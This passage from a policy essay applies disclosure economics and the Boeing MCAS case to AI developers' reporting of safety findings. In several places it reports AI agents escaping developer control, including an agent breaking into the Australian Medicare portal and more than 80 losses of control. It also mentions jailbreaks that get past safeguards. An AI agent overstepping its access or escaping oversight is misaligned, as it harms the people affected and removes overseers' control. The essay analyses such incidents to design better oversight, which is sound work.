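Pilots can report only what they see, and their manual did not mention MCAS because Boeing had removed it. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft's nose kept pitching down on a flight to Jakarta. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew which switches would stop it. The captain recorded the warning lights in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew lacked the most useful information. The flight was in Indonesia, outside the American reporting system, but even an immediate report to the ASRS could have described only an aircraft that kept diving. An analyst would still have had to work out why.

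Boeing's engineers were better able to explain the cause. The ASRS is open to anyone, so one of them could have written to NASA about the simulator test. But the FAA's immunity would have done little to protect that engineer, because the test result broke no rule and any punishment would more likely have come from Boeing. NASA could have passed on the warning, but it cannot demand a company's documents or order a design change, so the FAA would have had to pursue it.

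Removing names works well when 100,000 people send in reports in a year, many of them about similar mistakes at busy airports, but if only a small group has seen a test, the details may still identify the writer. An AI company's employees would face the same problem. If someone on the OpenAI team that noticed agents online in May 2026 had reported it anonymously, the company would have had a short list of possible authors.

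## How competition changes what a developer will disclose

Boeing was competing with Airbus when it withheld a worrying simulator result, and AI developers compete at least as hard. But competition can also encourage disclosure, because a company with good safety results may win customers by publishing them. Economists have worked out when this forces companies with bad results to publish too, and why it often does not.

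### Why silence should unravel

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller may refuse to give the number but may not lie about it. If the seller promises "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, however low it is.

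Suppose AI developers have each tested a model and given it a safety score from 0 to 1, with all scores equally likely. If nobody published, customers would assume a score of 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Customers would then know that the silent developers averaged 0.25, and those between 0.25 and 0.5 would publish as well. This process, which economists call *unraveling*, continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

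Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman and a buyer, and suggested it could also apply to a regulated firm and its regulator. Neither result depends on competition. Grossman chose a monopolist without repeat customers because such a seller is most tempted to mislead. If his argument held for AI, California would need only SB 53's ban on false statements, because developers would disclose everything else voluntarily.

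The argument depends on assumptions that AI developers and their customers often don't meet.

| Assumption | How it can fail for AI |
|---|---|
| Anyone can check a statement at no cost, so sellers tell the truth | Checking a safety result may take an auditor months |
| Disclosure costs the seller nothing | A full report may contain trade secrets or dangerous prompts |
| Buyers know that the seller has the information | The developer may never have run the test |
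| Buyers assume the worst about whatever is missing | Customers may not look for safety results, or may care more about price |
| Buyers can take in everything the seller sends | A summary has room for only a few results |

Milgrom also worked out what happens when the last assumption fails and the buyer can absorb only a few pieces of information. The salesman reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst of those reported. Likewise, a developer with 40 test results and a one-page filing would report the most flattering results. An official could allow for this only if she knew how many results there were.

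Grossman considered warranties for qualities that are too costly to describe or check. A carmaker that cannot prove its cars are well built can promise to pay when they break down, and a buyer has reason to distrust one that refuses. A developer could similarly promise to pay for damage caused by its agents. This promise would be a useful signal about break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but not about a catastrophe that would cost more than the developer owns.

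Unraveling has not happened among Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for the great majority of the models it counted. Customers either did not assume the worst about these models or did not care enough to choose others. The Future of Life Institute acted more like Milgrom's skeptical buyer when it gave four companies an F for risk assessment, but companies lose few sales over a poor grade from a non-profit.

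### The cost of informing rivals

A company usually loses something when competitors can read what it discloses. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) surveys the models that followed Grossman's, including Verrecchia's 1983 model, in which a company pays a fixed cost whenever it discloses. The most important such cost is the *proprietary cost*, which is what a company loses because rivals learn from its disclosure.

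For the safety scores above, let *c* be what a developer loses by publishing, measured on the same scale, and let *t* be the score at which a developer gains equally from publishing and staying silent. At that score, publishing is worth *t* − *c* and silence is worth *t*/2, the average score of the developers that stay silent. Setting these equal gives *t* = 2*c*.

With a cost of 0.2, the worst 40 percent of developers stay silent. A developer with a score of 0.3 would be left with 0.1 after the cost of publishing, but customers assume its score is 0.2 if it stays silent. With a cost of 0.3, the worst 60 percent stay silent, including some that are safer than average. Customers judge the silent group correctly on average, but they can't tell a developer with a score of 0.55 from one with 0.05. Once the cost reaches 0.5, even the safest developer has no reason to publish.

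Better tests can lower the threshold for disclosure. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) reports a later result by Verrecchia that companies disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding it then hurts them more. AI tests are often imprecise. Customers can learn much less about a model's true failure rate from 50 requests, as in the invented biology test, than from 5,000.

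Treating the cost of disclosure as fixed is a simplification. In the Stanford lecture notes *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith mentions the common criticism that the cost should depend on what the company discloses. This is probably true for AI. Publishing a clean biology test does a developer little harm, while a useful account of a failed one may show how the developer's filters work. The developers with the worst results would then have the most to lose from publishing them.

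Economists disagree about whether more competition increases or reduces disclosure. Verrecchia describes models in which the threat of a new competitor encourages a company to disclose more, and others in which competition between existing producers makes it disclose less. The second kind seems closer to the situation of the leading AI developers, which already sell similar products, but they also face new competitors. The number of developers alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much they will disclose.

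Verrecchia also suggests that proprietary costs fall over time, which would explain why companies release some information late. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 fit this explanation well, since the results were already out of date when the companies published them and could do less damage to sales.

Fear of helping rivals is a poor explanation for OpenAI's delay in describing the warnings of May and June 2026. Rivals could have learned little about building a better model from hearing that on-call staff had let a test continue. Embarrassment and the risk of lawsuits are more likely reasons. In Boeing's case, too, the known cost of openness came mainly from a customer, Southwest Airlines, rather than from anything Airbus might have learned. The formula still applies to such costs, but protecting trade secrets would not remove them.

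### When outsiders do not know whether a test took place

A company may stay silent even if disclosure costs nothing and would not help its rivals. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why. One of them, which Smith explains in his notes, assumes that the company may have no information. A company without test results cannot prove that it has none, so a company with bad results can pass for one that never ran the test.

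Suppose customers think there is a probability *p* that a developer has not run a test. An untested developer has an expected safety score of 0.5, and this raises the average score of all the silent ones. A developer with a score of exactly *t* will gain equally from publishing and staying silent when

*t* = [*p*/2 + (1 − *p*)*t*²/2] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*t*].

The right-hand side is the average score of the silent group, which combines developers without results and tested developers with scores below *t*. Solving the equation gives *t* = √*p* / (1 + √*p*). If *p* is 25 percent, the worst third of the tested developers hide their results. If it is 4 percent, only the worst sixth do. If customers are certain that every developer has run the test, all developers again disclose their results.

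The disclosures of 2026 fit this account better than one in which disclosure hurts a developer only by informing its rivals. Before July, a developer that hadn't reported any escaped agents might have had none, or might not have looked. The attack on Hugging Face gave every developer a reason to search its records, so silence afterwards was harder to explain innocently. Anthropic and Google later disclosed incidents of their own. This doesn't prove that they feared what people would conclude from their silence, since they might simply have searched and found something.

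A developer may also be silent because it really doesn't know about a problem. OpenAI apparently took weeks to learn that its agent had broken into the Australian Medicare portal. An outsider who assumed during those weeks that OpenAI was hiding something serious would have been right about the danger but wrong about what the company knew. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes a similar point about witnesses, since listeners may doubt how much a witness knows as well as whether the witness is telling all of it.

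It would help if developers published a dated list of the tests they have run, even if the results stay private. An auditor could check the list against the company's computing records, and a developer that had listed a biology test could no longer pretend that it had nothing to report. Keeping results confidential without such a list would not solve this problem, because the regulator cannot tell whether they exist either.

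### Penalties that discourage audits

Developers can also choose not to learn something they might have to report. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how the Coors Brewing Company reviewed its Colorado brewery and found that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then used Coors's disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about without the company's review.

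A company that expects such treatment may decide not to audit. Suppose a safety audit costs 1 and has a 20 percent chance of finding a defect that costs 10 to repair. If the company doesn't audit, the same defect has a 30 percent chance of being discovered later, at a cost of 60. The table shows the average cost of each choice, along with three possible changes.

| Choice | Calculation | Average cost |
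|---|---|---|
| Audit | 1 + 0.2 × 10 | 3 |
| Do not audit | 0.2 × 0.3 × 60 | 3.6 |
| Audit, with a penalty of 5 for each reported defect | 1 + 0.2 × (10 + 5) | 4 |
| Audit, with 1 in lost sales because the audit delays the release | 1 + 1 + 0.2 × 10 | 4 |
| Do not audit, with an extra fine of 10 if the defect comes to light | 0.2 × 0.3 × (60 + 10) | 4.2 |

Without a penalty, the company saves 0.6 on average by auditing. A penalty of 5, or any penalty above 3, makes it cheaper not to audit. Competition can also make it cheaper not to audit, even without a penalty, if the company loses enough customers to a rival while its staff run the tests. Both the penalty and the lost customers discourage an audit that would have found the defect before it hurt anyone.

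A company could also find a defect in an audit, repair it and tell nobody. The public would at least get the repair, but other developers whose systems have the same defect would get no warning.

Pfaff and Sanchirico found that ordinary fines cannot solve this problem. If a regulator sets fines so that companies repair what they find, companies will still investigate too little, because investigating makes the regulator more likely to find the harm too. They prefer a higher fine for companies that did not investigate. The last row of the table shows how the higher fine can make the audit worthwhile again, even with a penalty of 5 on reported defects.

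A regulator may not know how hard a company looked for problems. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest judging this by evidence such as whether the company disclosed the problem, whether it tried to fix it, and whether the regulator relied on the company's own audit to find it. For AI, an external auditor could provide more direct evidence by reading test logs. Without such a check, a developer could run a few easy tests and claim to have investigated.

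The case against OpenAI resembles Coors's in that California's complaint cites a figure that came from the company, more than 80 losses of control. A developer that had never counted such events would have given the state no figure to cite, and other companies' lawyers may have noticed this.

OpenAI paid for a large search of its records while several states were investigating it. This is consistent with the theory, because the search began after the Hugging Face attack, when outsiders were much more likely to find further incidents. If the chance of discovery in the example rose from 30 to 50 percent, the expected loss from not auditing would be 6, and the company would audit despite the penalty. The theory mainly predicts too little searching before an accident. OpenAI did miss warnings in May and June, but nobody has shown that fear of penalties was the reason.

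### Reduced penalties for companies that report themselves

A government can reduce the penalty for companies that report their own violations and still punish them. Kaplow and Shavell, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identify two advantages of this approach. The authorities save the expense of finding those offenders, and the offenders face a smaller but certain penalty instead of the risk of a larger one.

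Suppose the fine for a violation is 50 and the authorities catch 30 percent of violators. Violators then pay 15 on average. If the government charges 14 to anyone who confesses, violators will prefer to confess, and breaking the rule will still cost almost as much as before.

This works if companies already know what they have done. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that Kaplow and Shavell assume this. In the earlier example, a charge of 14 would stop the audit because the company could avoid the charge by not looking. When only a costly test can reveal a danger, the penalty has to fall much further, perhaps to zero.

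The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) came close to this in its Audit Policy, adopted in 1995 and revised in 2000. The EPA divides a fine into a part that reflects the seriousness of the violation and a part that takes away what the company gained from it. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) explains that a company can avoid the first part entirely if it found the violation through a systematic audit programme, reports it unprompted within 21 days of discovery, corrects it within 60 days and takes steps to prevent a recurrence. If it found the violation some other way but meets the other conditions, the EPA reduces the first part by 75 percent.

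The company must still pay back what it gained, so it can't profit by polluting and then reporting it. The policy also excludes repeated violations and any that caused or may cause serious harm. A similar exclusion for serious harm would be a mistake in AI, because it would deny the reduced penalty to a developer that found its model giving dangerous biological help, which is the kind of finding regulators most need.

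By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. The EPA presented this as a success, but Pfaff and Sanchirico wanted to know how serious the violations were. They compared about 3,400 violations companies had disclosed under the policy with violations the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement between 1994 and 1999.

| Type of violation | Audit Policy | Ordinary enforcement |
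|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |

One telephone company, GTE, accounted for 511 violations because it failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. A missing notice can matter because firefighters need to know what is in a burning building. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore also compared the fines that the EPA proposed before any reduction. By that measure too, the self-reported violations seemed less serious. The exclusion of serious harm may explain part of the difference, since it gave companies less reason to report their worst violations.

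AI developers may make similar choices about what to disclose. OpenAI promptly told JFrog about a flaw in JFrog's software but took much longer to describe its own staff's decisions. The Frontier Model Forum's members say they share jailbreaks, which embarrass no particular developer because they are a known problem for all of them. A regulator that counted reports could repeat the EPA's mistake of treating many small disclosures as proof that it was hearing about large problems too.

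*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) gives a more favourable picture of companies that report their own violations. It found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better with the rules and improved their environmental performance. Regulators had also shifted their enforcement effort away from these companies, and the results suggest this trust was justified.

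The two studies are compatible, because a company that reports a missing notice may tell the EPA little about its emissions but still show that it checks its own work. But companies choose whether to report, so Toffel and Short's results are better evidence that self-reporting identifies careful companies than that it makes companies more careful. In a 2008 version of the study, they found strong evidence of fewer toxic accidents at facilities with clean past records, but no such improvement at facilities with worse records.

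AI regulators should be slow to reduce inspections in return for reports, because frontier developers have little compliance history and several have lost control of their agents. Short says in *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, that watching companies works better than warning them. Regulators could lower the penalty when a developer reports a defect but keep inspecting that developer as often as before.

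Any reduction in penalties would also have to cover the laws under which developers face lawsuits. California sued OpenAI under public nuisance and consumer laws, not SB 53, so a lower penalty under SB 53 alone would not have made it safer for OpenAI to share its records.

### Racing with and without knowledge of rivals

So far, disclosure has been good for the public even when it was bad for the company. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) describes a case in which it can be bad for everyone. In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much effort to put into safety, which slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety effort wins. The more effort the winner put into safety, the less likely its AI is to cause a disaster that harms everyone.

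A two-company version of the model shows why information can be dangerous. Each company's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. Each company chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins, and cares only about winning with a safe AI.

If neither company knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses full safety. Cutting safety would help it win a little more often but would make each win worth less. If both capabilities are public, the company that is behind cuts its safety to zero, because losing is as bad for it as a disaster. The leader can then be only as safe as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.4, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be completely safe and still win.

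The middle column of the table shows the average chance of disaster in this race. In the right-hand column, capability ranges only from 0 to 1, and each company values a safe win by its rival half as much as its own.

| What each company knows | Rival's safe win worth nothing | Rival's safe win worth half, narrower range |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 56% |
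| Both | 42% | 42% |

Learning the rival's capability increases the danger in the middle column but reduces it in the right-hand column, where the company that is behind has something to lose from a disaster and so cuts safety less. The danger of revealing capabilities therefore depends on how hostile the companies are, how much capability matters and how close the race is, and it is greatest when the disclosure reveals a narrow lead.

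Real developers know much about their own models and can test their rivals' public ones, so none of them can return to the safe case in the first row. New information would mainly concern unreleased models. The cases of 2026 don't show whether such information makes developers more careless. Some developers weakened their pledges to pause because competitors might not pause. This is evidence of the competitive pressure the model describes, but not that better information about rivals increased it.

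The model supports secrecy about capabilities but not about hazards. If a developer reveals that its next model can do eight hours of programming without help, its rival learns how far behind it is. If the developer reveals a prompt that gets past its biological safeguards, the rival can fix its own filters without learning who is ahead. Sharing the fix may also reduce the pressure to cut corners, because the rival then needs less time to make its model safe.

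Smith explains that a company will gladly disclose good news, such as significant progress on a new technology, if it also discourages competitors. A developer may therefore publicize an impressive capability without disclosing that a safeguard failed. OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise what their new models can do, but OpenAI's public incident log lists far fewer events than the company acknowledged to California.

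Some audit findings reveal both a safety risk and a model's capabilities. For example, a test showing that a model can help design a pathogen is a warning to other developers and a sign of the model's scientific ability. The developer could share the type of request and the safeguard that stopped it with rivals, and give the capability scores only to the government. Developers should also treat the length of a safety delay as capability information, because rivals can use it to estimate how much time they have to catch up.

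### How mandatory, simultaneous and confidential reports change the incentives

A duty to report removes the choice that lets 40 or 60 percent of companies stay silent in Verrecchia's model. Each developer is still harmed by informing its rivals, but it also learns from their reports. Smith notes that a proprietary disclosure can benefit others even when the company making it only loses, which is the main economic argument for requiring disclosure.

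But a duty to disclose findings can lead developers to look for fewer problems. The audit example shows why some developers will stop looking if a law punishes reported defects and does not require tests. The EU's Code avoids much of this problem by requiring developers to carry out assessments as well as report the results, whereas SB 53 lets a developer reduce what it must report by assessing less.

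Simultaneous reporting addresses developers' fear of disclosing first. Suppose two developers have each found a flaw that may also affect the other's model. Each would gain 2 from reading the other's report, because it could then repair its own model. A developer that discloses alone loses 3 in sales to its rival. The table shows one developer's gain or loss.

| | Rival discloses | Rival stays silent |
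|---|---|---|
| **Developer discloses** | 2 | −3 |
| **Developer stays silent** | 5 | 0 |

Each developer does better by staying silent, whatever its rival does. Both therefore stay silent and get a payoff of 0, although each would get 2 if both disclosed. Agreeing on a date would not be enough, because either could still send nothing. A trusted third party could instead collect both reports and release them only once both had arrived. Neither developer could then disclose alone, so each would choose between both disclosing, with a payoff of 2, and neither disclosing, with a payoff of 0.

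Kolt and colleagues' reciprocity rule works in a similar way, but someone would have to check the quality of the reports. Otherwise a developer could report a trivial problem and receive a serious warning in return. The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic avoided this because each company tested the other's models, so neither could choose which of its own failures to disclose.

Confidential reports lower the cost of disclosure by keeping the details from rivals and the public. In Verrecchia's model, reducing this cost from 0.3 to 0.05 would cut the share of companies that stay silent from 60 to 10 percent. This assumes that the recipient still rewards good results and thinks worse of silent companies, as customers do in the model. An agency that stores reports without reading them offers no such reward, so developers have little reason to volunteer anything, however secure the agency's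 files are.

American nuclear plants receive confidential grades that still have consequences, because the utilities share a reputation and their insurer charges less for plants with good grades. AI regulators could create a similar incentive by inspecting a developer more often when its reports are missing or vague. Officials would then apply Milgrom's skepticism toward withheld information in private, giving a developer with decent results a reason to disclose them.
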